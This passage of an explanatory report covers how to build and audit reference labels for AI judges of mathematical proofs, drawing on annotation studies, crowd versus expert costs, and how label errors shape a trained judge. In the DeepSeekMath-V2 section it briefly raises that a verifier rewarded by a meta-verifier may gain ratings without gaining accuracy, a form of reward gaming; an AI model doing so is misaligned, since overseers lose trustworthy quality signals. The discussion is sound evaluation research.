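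Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked the 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is higher when the true errors are near the top. A random order scored 14.7%, and ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen a label scored 32.5%. Ranking by the four annotators' label counts alone scored 40.8%, and using their verdicts on each other's explanations scored 46.5%. Because the last two scores come from the same four people, the difference between them suggests that reading reasons helps, apart from any advantage trained annotators have over a crowd. The procedure took each annotator about 26 hours in the first round and 15 in the second. Auditing only the items with disagreement would take proportionally less time.

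In 2026, Chew and colleagues used the same data to study what predicts an error under different definitions of error. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher than on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own explanation were about a third lower. People who depart from the majority on an ambiguous item therefore tend to have a reason they still accept later. The first result is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations to identify the ambiguous items.

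Chew and colleagues also modelled who accepted whose explanations. Acceptance depended about as much on who was judging (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale) as on the item (0.97), and hardly at all on who had written the explanation (0.13). Some pairs also accepted each other's explanations more or less often than their general habits would predict (0.48). The researchers see this pattern as evidence, but not proof, of real differences in interpretation. Two people may accept each other's explanations because they share a bad shortcut, or because both lack the expertise to see what is wrong. With four annotators, there are also few pairs to compare.

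The number of labellers who change their minds in the audit depends partly on how strict they are. A strict labeller will find fewer objections reasonable than a lenient one, so the developer should compare labellers before treating a low rate of changed verdicts as a sign of ambiguity.

### What agreement after discussion proves

Many projects, unlike VariErr, ask annotators to talk until they reach a joint verdict. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure for ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience at the level of a national olympiad or the Putnam, a North American university competition, scored the solutions from 0 to 7.

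In a pilot, two experts independently graded 108 solutions, three for each of 36 problems. They discussed their disagreements, refined the grading protocol and passed on what they had learned. In the main round, two experts graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, leaving about 22 solutions with a larger gap. The team chose the doubly graded problems by competition and year, not at random, so agreement on the remaining problems could have differed.

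Whenever two scores differed by more than one point, the experts explained their reasons to each other. They had to agree first on whether the solution was incorrect (0), made partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7), and then on a score.

This threshold suits a seven-point scale but not the developer's pass mark of five. Scores of four and five differ by only one point, so they wouldn't trigger a discussion, yet they lead to opposite validity labels. She should review every pair in which one score passes and the other fails, however close they are.

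ProofBench also shows how much a grade can depend on the written rules. Its experts graded with a marking scheme that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted for each problem, and they judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Ma and colleagues then tested a grader based on OpenAI's o3 with new schemes that Gemini generated from the same prompt. The grader's average distance from the experts' scores rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. The problems and solutions hadn't changed, so the new schemes must have divided the credit differently or been worse. Two labellers with different private marking schemes could disagree for the same reason.

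When two experts reach a consensus by pointing to a false step, the result is strong evidence, since anyone can check the step. Otherwise, the consensus shows only that both were willing to sign the same verdict. It isn't equivalent to two independent readings, and it may hide several things:

- One person may have deferred to the other's seniority or confidence.
- Two graders may have split the difference. If one gives three points and the other seven, a compromise of five passes the solution with a score neither of them chose.
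- Both may have followed the same outside opinion. ProofBench's experts worked together in meeting rooms and could consult an AI-generated judgement of each solution. If that judgement missed a flaw, both experts may have been less likely to look for it.

Readers can't tell from agreement after discussion how often any of these things happened, but that doesn't mean ProofBench's final scores are wrong.

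The developer can reduce deference by having labellers exchange written, anonymous reasons, as in VariErr, and by saving the original verdicts. She can measure it by adding to the audit some solutions that both labellers correctly accepted, each with an invented objection to a sound step. If a labeller gives in to 6 of 30 false objections, that labeller's other concessions need checking too. A specific flaw is easier to demonstrate than the absence of one, so most changes should go from "valid" to "invalid" even without deference. The direction of the changes alone is therefore not enough to detect it.

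The third reader can also defer, so she shouldn't know who wrote which reason. She should also be allowed to answer that the criterion doesn't settle the case. If she has to choose "valid" or "invalid", an ambiguous case will be recorded the same way as a corrected mistake.

### Letting labellers mark every defensible verdict

The first two labellers face the same restriction when the form offers only "valid" and "invalid". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and compares it with asking for a response set, meaning every verdict the labeller considers reasonable. With two options, the response set can be only "valid", only "invalid", or both, so a forced choice loses information whenever someone would have marked both.

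They describe what happens to that information as

O = F(Eθ*)

θ* is the share of labellers who would choose each response set after careful thought. E adds lapses of attention, and F describes how people pick one verdict when they consider both reasonable. O is the share of forced-choice labels that each verdict receives.

Suppose that, for one solution, 30% of labellers would accept only "valid", 10% only "invalid" and 60% either, and that nobody makes a careless error. If those 60% choose "invalid" nine times in ten when they have to pick one, "valid" receives 30% + 6% = 36% of the labels. A majority vote records "invalid", and a judge that answers "valid" counts as wrong, although 90% of labellers would accept its answer. The labels would look the same if 36% of labellers accepted only "valid" and 64% only "invalid", but then most would reject the judge's answer. Collecting more forced-choice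 labels can't distinguish these two situations.

Forcing labellers to choose one verdict on open cases can change which judge scores best. Imagine 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are open cases where labellers accept either verdict but usually pick "invalid" when forced to choose. Judge X makes 90 mistakes on the other 900 solutions and matches the forced labels on 90 of the open cases. Judge Y makes 45 mistakes on the 900 and matches the forced labels on 10 of the open cases. Scored against the forced labels, X gets 90% and Y gets 86.5%, but X is ahead only because it agrees more often with the labellers' forced choices on open cases. If either verdict counts as correct on those cases, X gets 91% and Y gets 95.5%.

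Guerdan and colleagues found such reversals with real models. In the first version of their paper, five commercial language models rated the toxicity of text, and the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The NeurIPS version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extended the experiments to 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. In the worst case, the usual method chose a judge that performed 30% worse. Losses should be smaller on tasks with more precise rules than toxicity rating.

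The model in the first version also assumes that all labellers lapse at the same rate and break ties in the same way. Chew and colleagues found that VariErr's annotators differed considerably in how often they rejected their own explanations, which gives some reason to doubt that lapse rates are equal. The case for collecting response sets doesn't depend on equal lapse rates, because a labeller who marks both verdicts tells the developer something she would otherwise have to infer.

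The developer could add a third option, "either verdict is defensible", and ask annotators who choose it to give a reason for each verdict, which would discourage them from using it to avoid a hard decision. She should also offer a separate "I don't know", as VariErr did, because being unable to follow a proof doesn't mean that both verdicts are defensible.

### Unreliable labellers and groups that differ

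Sometimes the developer has many labels but not the labellers' reasons for them, for example because the labellers have left. She can then look for patterns in who disagrees with whom. If pure and applied mathematicians have different standards of proof, a method that assumes one true label per item may treat the smaller group as unreliable.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that lets each known group of labellers have its own true label for every item. Each labeller has a competence, which is the probability that she gives her group's true label on an item. Otherwise, she answers according to her own pattern of errors. If applied mathematicians regularly accept solutions that pure mathematicians reject, the model infers a different label for each group on those solutions. If one applied mathematician keeps disagreeing with both groups, the model lowers its estimate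 of her competence.

The evidence that NUTMEG can separate mistakes from real disagreement comes from synthetic data, where the true labels are known. Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, who gave five labels to each of 500 items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, while methods that assume a single truth got worse at recovering the smaller group's labels as the groups disagreed more. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label per item. However, the simulated annotators behaved much as NUTMEG assumes annotators do, so the test was easier than real labelling would be.

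The simulations also showed two weaknesses that matter for validity labels. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did. On proofs, where most disagreements may be slips, its results could therefore indicate differences in standards that don't exist. NUTMEG also needs more labels per item when a group is small. For a group making up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on that group's labels, but a group making up 10% would have needed more than 15 for the same accuracy.

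On real data, Ivey and colleagues could test only whether the cleaned labels helped a model predict how new annotators from each group would answer. The labels helped with ratings of politeness but made no significant difference for ratings of offensiveness. These tests don't show that NUTMEG correctly separated mistakes from group differences, because nobody knew the true labels.

NUTMEG also can't distinguish a different standard from a shared mistake. If every labeller without training in number theory accepts the same misuse of a theorem, the model will treat their verdict as the correct label for that group. The developer could use NUTMEG to find groups worth auditing, but she would still have to read the labellers' reasons.

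### Sorting the 180 disagreements

In this invented example of an audit, the developer reviews all 180 disagreements on the harder problems. In 121 cases, one of the two labellers changes her verdict after reading the other's reason. In the remaining 59, neither does.

| After reading the other's reason | Overlooked flaw or false objection | Unclear rule | Open case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
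| One labeller changed her verdict | 112 | 8 | 1 | 121 |
| Neither changed her verdict | 14 | 34 | 11 | 59 |
| Total | 126 | 42 | 12 | 180 |

If the developer had relied on changes of mind alone, she would have misclassified 23 cases. In nine of them, a labeller gave way on a question the criterion didn't settle. In the other 14, a labeller defended a mistake.

She corrects the reference labels for the 126 mistakes. In 105, one labeller had missed a flaw, so she sets the label to "invalid". In the other 21, one labeller had objected to a sound step, so she sets it to "valid".

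Of the 42 unclear cases, 30 concern skipped algebra and 12 concern theorems that a solution uses without naming. She writes a rule for each issue and searches the 820 agreed solutions for the same features. Unless one labeller was consistently stricter than the other, she should expect to find at least 42 more affected solutions there, because even labellers who each decided by tossing a coin would disagree only half the time. The labellers then relabel all the affected solutions under the new rules. They now agree on 36 of the original 42. A third reader traces four of the remaining six disagreements to slips, and the other two turn out to be open.

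That leaves 14 open cases, for which the developer keeps both verdicts and both reasons.

The audit also lowers her estimate of the label error rate. Setting aside the 42 unclear and 12 open cases from the first round leaves 946 solutions, with 126 disagreements. The formula then gives an error rate of 7.2% instead of 10%. Removing a similar number of unclear and open cases from the agreed solutions would raise it only to about 7.6%. Neither figure allows for flaws that both labellers tend to miss.

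## Choosing between experts, crowd workers and model-assisted labelling

In the audit, 105 of the 126 mistakes were flaws that one labeller had missed. An expert would probably have missed fewer, but one expert verdict costs as much as several from less qualified people, or a great many from a language model. How far the cheaper verdicts can replace the expert's depends mostly on how subtle the flaws are.

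### What expertise changes

Suppose three quarters of the invalid solutions contain an ordinary flaw, such as a wrong sign, and the rest contain a subtle one, such as a theorem used where one of its conditions fails. Suppose also that non-experts miss 12% of the ordinary flaws and 70% of the subtle ones, and that their errors are independent within each kind. A single non-expert then misses about 27% of all flaws. A majority vote of five misses 22%, because it catches nearly all the ordinary flaws but misses 84% of the subtle ones. A very large crowd would miss 25%, because the majority would be wrong on every subtle flaw. One expert who misses 3% of ordinary flaws and 15% of subtle ones misses 6% overall.

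The developer could instead reject a solution whenever any of the five non-experts objects. That would cut the share of subtle flaws missed to 17%, but if each non-expert wrongly rejects 2% of valid solutions, the group would wrongly reject nearly 10%. The group would also still miss any flaw that no non-expert can see.

In an example from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim in its solution to an olympiad-level problem but proved it for only one input. The human annotators noticed this subtle flaw, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Outside mathematics, specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) read AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. Five of them worried that non-experts would believe statements that sounded plausible but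 were wrong.

Several cheap labels from crowd workers can replace one expert label when most adults can do the task. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues compared labels from online crowd workers with expert labels on five language tasks, such as rating the emotion in a headline. They found that a few non-expert labels per item were often enough to match one expert.

A reference answer can also reduce the expertise a task needs, because the labeller only has to compare two texts. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a non-expert who had the correct answers labelled 200 free-text answers about medical images and agreed with a language model on 96.5% of them. No clinician checked the labels, so the agreement is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy. A reference solution helps less with proofs, since a valid proof may use a different method.

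Checking facts is harder for a crowd than rating headlines. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked workers on the online platform Prolific to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, and compared their verdicts with labels from more reliable raters. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, counting "can't confidently assess" as an error. A majority vote of about five workers was right 80.6% of the time. If every worker had been equally likely to err on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that workers tended to make errors on the same sentences.

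Practice helped more than voting. In a later round, individual workers from the same pool, by then more experienced at the task, were right 82.7% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers dropping out.

### Screening labellers and paying for review

Asking people whether they are experts is a poor way to find experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people could tell whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students of English were right 80.8% of the time, although they were not native speakers and the crowd workers were. The platform's question about "English language" probably did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

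Attention checks don't guarantee attentive crowd workers either. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowd workers to evaluate summaries. They filtered applicants, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check, but only 24% passed. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgements. Checking a page of algebra takes at least as much attention as evaluating a summary.

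Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, describe a more demanding process for labelling 1,994 AI answers. They chose professionals with degrees, relevant knowledge and experience of similar work, and trained them on model examples. The annotators then had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks, all of which the team checked. Three annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Their agreement was 0.79 on a version of Fleiss' kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The reference answers and the partial credit both help to explain that figure, but the effect of the screening can't be determined without a comparison group of unscreened annotators.

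An 80% threshold is also unreliable on a short test. A candidate who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing with 20 test solutions, but only about a 2% chance with 100. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because a candidate who accepts every solution scores 80% if four fifths of them are valid. The developer should therefore set a separate limit on missed flaws, and test candidates on flaws that language models actually made and experts confirmed.

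Labels from well-screened annotators still need review. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models. They gave the annotators the official solutions and put every label through three rounds of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, for a reported total of over 500 hours. The reviewers checked existing labels, which is quicker than labelling from scratch, but a reviewer can accept a wrong label that she would not have given herself.

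Experts still disagree on some outputs. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three verdicts on each of 1,200 AI responses. Most of the responses answered business and finance questions that financial professionals had written to have unambiguous answers, and the same professionals graded those responses using reference solutions. Across the whole set, the three annotators unanimously chose "correct" or "incorrect" for only 54% of responses. Another 14% had either no majority or a majority for "not sure", and the researchers excluded them from their experiments.

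### Language models as labellers

A strong model can already label some solutions about as well as a careful person. Pandit and colleagues' annotators found 158 of the 200 solutions flawed. GPT-5 accepted 10 of the flawed solutions and rejected 6 of the 42 valid ones. GPT-4.1, released earlier the same year, accepted 126 of the 158. Weaker models generally marked almost every step correct, so using one as a labeller would leave many flawed steps marked correct in the training set. Newer models should do better than GPT-5, but the developer has to measure how often they miss flaws in her own solutions.

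Human labels are not always better than a model's. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared human and model annotations that marked errors or propaganda techniques in texts. Without knowing whether a person or a model had made each annotation, the researchers judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations and 45.3% of 108 human annotations correct.

A model is least reliable as a labeller on problems it can't solve. Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the correct response from each pair, using its own answer to the question as a reference. Its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. Giving the models a human-written reference recovered much of the lost agreement, but the references have to be right. The researchers examined 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right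 answer by invalid reasoning.

Writing and checking each finance question and its reference took about an hour. The same reference can be used for every response to a question, so if the 1,000 solutions are eight attempts at each of 125 problems, the developer needs only 125 references. Competition organisers have often already published these references.

Agreement between a model and human labels is weaker evidence when the humans are not experts. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human judgements. For ratings on a scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert ratings also come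 largely from different datasets, so differences between the tasks could explain the result. On DICES-350, a safety dataset with both kinds of label, GPT-4o agreed with neither group, with a kappa of −0.20 for the experts and −0.22 for the crowd.

Other studies differ on whether models judge more like experts or lay people. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), lay users agreed with a model's verdicts on dietetics and mental health 80% of the time, more often than specialists did. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations on which models agreed with experts rather than the crowd. The developer can't assume either pattern for proofs. If fluent writing makes both her model and her non-experts more likely to accept a solution, the model will add little as a check on them, and an expert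 has to read some of the solutions they all accept.

### From expert scores to automatic labels

Shao and colleagues used expert labels at the start of their work on DeepSeekMath-V2 but none by the end. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs and refine them over several rounds, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. They then trained the judge, which they call the verifier, to match these scores.

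To discourage the verifier from inventing flaws, they added a second model, the meta-verifier. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, on whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on these scores and multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output is in the right format and 0 otherwise, s′ is the verifier's score, and s is the expert's score. An analysis that gave the correct score but invented a flaw could now receive no reward. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and training rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise may reflect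 analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more accurate.

As the proof writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses for each proof, to point out possible flaws. They then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of them support it.
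3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't give an agreement rate or the number of proofs checked.

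Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier sometimes misses. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will find it at least once 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, every proof with that flaw receives a 1, and the next verifier learns from that label. Leaving out the unsettled proofs also removes some of the hardest cases from the training data.

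There is some indirect evidence that the final verifier works. Shao and colleagues used it to select proofs for 24 problems from three recent competitions, and experts then graded the proofs. The experts gave the 2024 Putnam proofs 118 out of 120 points. The problems they considered fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. But these are the best proofs from a long search, so their grades are weak evidence of how often an ordinary training proof wrongly received a 1.

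A developer who copies this method can measure that error by having an expert read a random 100 of the proofs labelled valid, without seeing the verifier's analyses. If the expert finds no flaws, the share of wrong labels among all the proofs labelled valid is probably below 3%, not counting flaws the expert missed.

### When labellers copy the model

A developer can keep human labellers and show them a model's suggestions, but the labellers may then adopt the model's errors. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, mainly about COVID-19 vaccination. Five workers labelled each quotation. A majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they could not see its suggestions, and 81–87% when they could.

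Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also made the workers more confident but no faster. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so when assisted labellers agree, it may be only because they all saw the same suggestion.

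Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show how many of the adopted labels were wrong. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task had reference labels, which let them separate useful advice from harmful. Nine groups of workers saw an AI assistant's output in different forms, and a tenth group worked unaided. On sentences where the assistant was unsure, the unaided workers were right 71.3% of the time when its verdict was correct and 61.5% of the time when the verdict was wrong.

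Workers who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict reached up to 86% accuracy when the verdict was correct. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group, despite several warnings that the information could be misleading, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong. In the later round, with more practised workers, showing only this material made no significant difference, and adding the reasoning and verdict lowered accuracy.

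Showing labellers a model's opinion can make their labels more accurate on average but less useful for correcting that model, because they copy its mistakes. Suppose a labeller working alone would miss 20 of 100 invalid solutions, and a model misses 10. If her errors are unrelated to the model's, she catches eight of the ten it missed. With the model's opinion in front of her, she misses only 5% of the invalid solutions it caught but half of those it didn't. She now misses about 10 in total instead of 20, but catches only five of the model's ten misses.

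To test whether labellers copy the model, the developer can give them solutions with flaws confirmed by an expert, showing half the labellers a false report that the model found no error and the other half no report. With 100 verdicts in each group, a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40% would be clear, since the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points. The developer should repeat the test as labellers gain experience, because Jain and colleagues found that the effect of assistance changed with practice.

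Hiding the model's label until the labeller has recorded a verdict can also limit copying. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labelling what messages reveal about their writers, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model had picked up some details the annotators missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

If labellers may use language models, the developer should record which ones they use. Krumdick and colleagues banned chatbots, while Pandit and colleagues allowed language models as aids. If a labeller consulted a model that the researchers later tested, the model's errors could have entered the labels and inflated its score.

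### Sending the difficult cases to experts

A developer with a limited budget for experts needs a way to choose which solutions the experts should read. Jain and colleagues based the choice on the AI's confidence. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. When the confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, they replaced the AI's verdict with the crowd's majority verdict. On those sentences the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the crowd could see the AI's evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

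Checking only the labels an AI is unsure of misses the errors it makes confidently. Under this scheme, no person checked the sentences above the confidence threshold, which contained about 125 of the AI's 236 errors.

A reviewing model that flags many outputs misses fewer errors but gives the expert more to check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of language models to check translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The author labelled 500 translations and found errors in 190. The panel flagged all but about five of these, along with roughly 100 translations that the author considered valid. An expert who read only the flagged translations would have read about 287 instead of 500.

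Now that the developer has clarified her rules, she can combine both ideas on a new batch of 1,000 solutions to the harder problems. Suppose 600 are valid, 300 have an ordinary flaw and 100 have a subtle one. The prices and error rates below are invented, but at these rates two non-experts would disagree over about 105 missed flaws and 24 false objections, close to the audit's 105 and 21.

| Reader | Cost per verdict | Ordinary flaws missed | Subtle flaws missed | Valid solutions rejected |
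|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | $5 | 12% | 70% | 2% |
| Model | $1 | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Expert | $50 | 3% | 15% | 1% |

If the readers err independently within each group of solutions, her options compare as follows.

| Who labels the 1,000 solutions | Cost | Invalid marked valid | Valid marked invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | $5,000 | 106 | 12 |
| Three non-experts, by majority | $15,000 | 90 | 1 |
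| Two non-experts; an expert decides their disagreements | $16,400 | 62 | fewer than 1 |
| The model; an expert decides what it rejects | $22,000 | 87 | 1 |
| Two non-experts and the model; an expert decides the non-experts' disagreements and the solutions that only the model rejects | $23,400 | 33 | 1 |
| One expert | $50,000 | 24 | 6 |

Sending the expert only the items on which the two non-experts disagree is a better use of money than hiring a third non-expert, but it doesn't catch 49 subtle flaws that both non-experts missed. Adding the model sends most of those to the expert too. The combined scheme makes almost as few errors as having an expert read everything, at less than half the cost.

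This result depends on the model finding 60% of the subtle flaws that both non-experts miss. If it tends to miss them too and finds only 20%, the scheme costs about the same but passes 49 invalid solutions instead of 33. To check which figure is closer, the developer can have the expert read a random 200 of the roughly 500 solutions that the non-experts and the model all accepted. The expert should find about seven flaws if the model's errors are independent of the non-experts', and about thirteen if the model finds only 20%. The extra reading would cost $10,000, bringing the total to about $33,400, a third less than paying an expert to read every solution.

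## What wrong labels do to a trained judge

The combined scheme would leave about 34 wrong labels among the 1,000 solutions, and a single non-expert would leave about 118. How much these labels harm a judge depends on how many there are, whether they favour one verdict, and whether they correlate with features of the solutions that the judge can detect.

### The probability a judge learns

Each solution is either valid or invalid, but the judge often can't tell which. Take all the solutions that look alike to it, and let p be the share that are valid. Labellers mark a valid solution "valid" with probability 1 − f and an invalid one "valid" with probability m. The share of these solutions that carry the label "valid" is therefore

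P(label valid | x) = (1 − f)p + m(1 − p)

where x stands for whatever the judge can see in the solution.

Supervised training pushes the judge towards this share, s, rather than p. If the judge gives these solutions the probability q, its average loss is −s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = s. With enough labels, the judge predicts what the labellers would write, including their mistakes.

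Rearranging the formula gives m + (1 − m − f)p, which rises in a straight line from m, for solutions that are certainly invalid, to 1 − f, for solutions that are certainly valid.

If both error rates equal e, the line becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. As long as e is below 50%, the line is above 0.5 exactly when p is. Equal random errors therefore make the judge less confident but leave its best verdict unchanged. With an error rate of 20%, the judge assigns a probability of 0.74 to a solution with a 90% chance of being valid and 0.26 to one with a 10% chance, so it still accepts the first and rejects the second.

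A judge can become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Suppose that 25 solutions contain the same false step, that the judge recognises the step, and that each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. About five of the 25 labels will be "valid". The chance that most of the labels are wrong is below one in 2,000, so the judge almost always learns to reject the step, even in solutions where the labeller missed it. Scoring the judge against the same people's labels will then count some of its correct verdicts as errors.

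Random errors make labels less informative. If a weak clue raises the chance that an output is valid from 45% to 55%, errors at a rate of e multiply that difference by 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.2 times as many at an error rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

### When misses outnumber false alarms

If m is 0.30 and f is 0.05, the judge learns 0.30 + 0.65p.

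| Chance that the solution is valid | Probability the judge learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 31% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.885 |
| 100% | 0.95 |

A judge that accepts solutions scoring above 0.5 will accept some with as little as a 31% chance of being valid. To accept only solutions that are more likely valid than not, the developer has to raise the cut-off to 0.625. More labels of the same quality wouldn't help, because they would only bring the judge's scores closer to the wrong probabilities.

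These rates are not extreme. In the last section's example, a single non-expert missed about 27% of all flaws and rejected 2% of valid solutions, so the correct cut-off is 0.62. For the running example's first two labellers, whose rates are 10% and 2%, it is 0.54. A judge trained on their labels that kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 would accept solutions with as little as a 45% chance of being valid, which is a much smaller mistake.

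The developer can leave the trained judge alone and convert its output:

p = (q − m)/(1 − m − f)

She would set the cut-off at 0.885 for a use that needs 90% confidence, such as rewarding another model. The conversion requires good estimates of m and f, from a third labeller or an expert's review. If she believed m was 0.20 when it was 0.30, she would set the cut-off for even odds at 0.575 and accept solutions with as little as a 42% chance of being valid. Corrected losses make the same adjustment during training.

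### Errors that follow the content

So far, every invalid solution has had the same chance of being labelled valid. But the non-experts in the last section missed 12% of ordinary flaws and 70% of subtle ones. Suppose the judge learns to recognise one subtle flaw perfectly, such as using a theorem when one of its conditions fails. Labellers marked 70% of the solutions with this flaw "valid", so the judge gives them a 0.70 probability of being valid and accepts them. If it trained on a majority vote of five non-experts, the probability would be 0.84.

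Moving the cut-off is a poor remedy here. A cut-off of 0.75 would catch this flaw, but it would also reject solutions whose only suspected flaw is an ordinary one, even when their chance of being valid is as high as 73%.

Labellers' habits can also give the judge a preference that has nothing to do with the criterion. Suppose half of fluent solutions and half of clumsy ones are valid, and labellers falsely reject 2% of valid solutions in both groups. If they miss 40% of the flaws in fluent solutions and 10% in clumsy ones, they will mark 69% of the fluent solutions "valid" and 54% of the clumsy ones. The judge will learn to treat fluency as evidence of validity, even though both groups are equally likely to be valid.

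The loss function cannot distinguish a systematic labelling error from a rule of the criterion, because learning either one helps the judge predict the labels. A random error has less influence because correct labels on similar solutions contradict it and outnumber it. When labellers make the same error every time a solution has a particular feature, the labels on similar solutions repeat the error instead of contradicting it.

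### How large models memorise wrong labels

Random errors average out only if the judge treats similar solutions alike. A large model can tell every training solution apart, so it can memorize each wrong label.

Labellers might mistakenly mark five of 100 similar valid solutions "invalid". In training, each label pulls on the judge's score with a strength equal to the gap between the judge's probability that the solution is valid and the label (1 for valid, 0 for invalid). When the judge gives all 100 a probability of 0.95, the 95 correct labels pull upwards with a strength of 0.05 each and the five wrong ones pull downwards with 0.95 each. Both totals are 4.75, so the score would settle there if the judge could not distinguish the solutions. A large model can reduce its loss further by linking "invalid" to something peculiar to each of the five, such as a variable name or an odd phrase.

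This tends to happen late in training. At first, the gradients from most labels point in the same direction, and the judge learns what many solutions have in common. Once it scores every solution in the group at 0.99, the five wrong labels account for 84% of the total gradient magnitude.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve problems, not to judge solutions, and found signs of memorisation. They rewarded each model for matching a reference answer, and for a chosen share of up to 2,048 problems they replaced the correct reference with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics, the training reward of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model hardly depended on how many references were wrong. The model learned wrong answers almost as fast as right ones, and its test scores fell once half the references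 were wrong. Qwen models from Alibaba kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of references wrong.

The same Llama model also memorised correct answers. With only eight training problems, it neared its maximum reward after 55 steps and improved by 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and improved by 29.7 points. Many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them. After Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model further pretraining on mathematical text and examples of worked reasoning, it improved even when 70% of the references were wrong. This is a reason for the developer to start from a model that already reasons well about mathematics.

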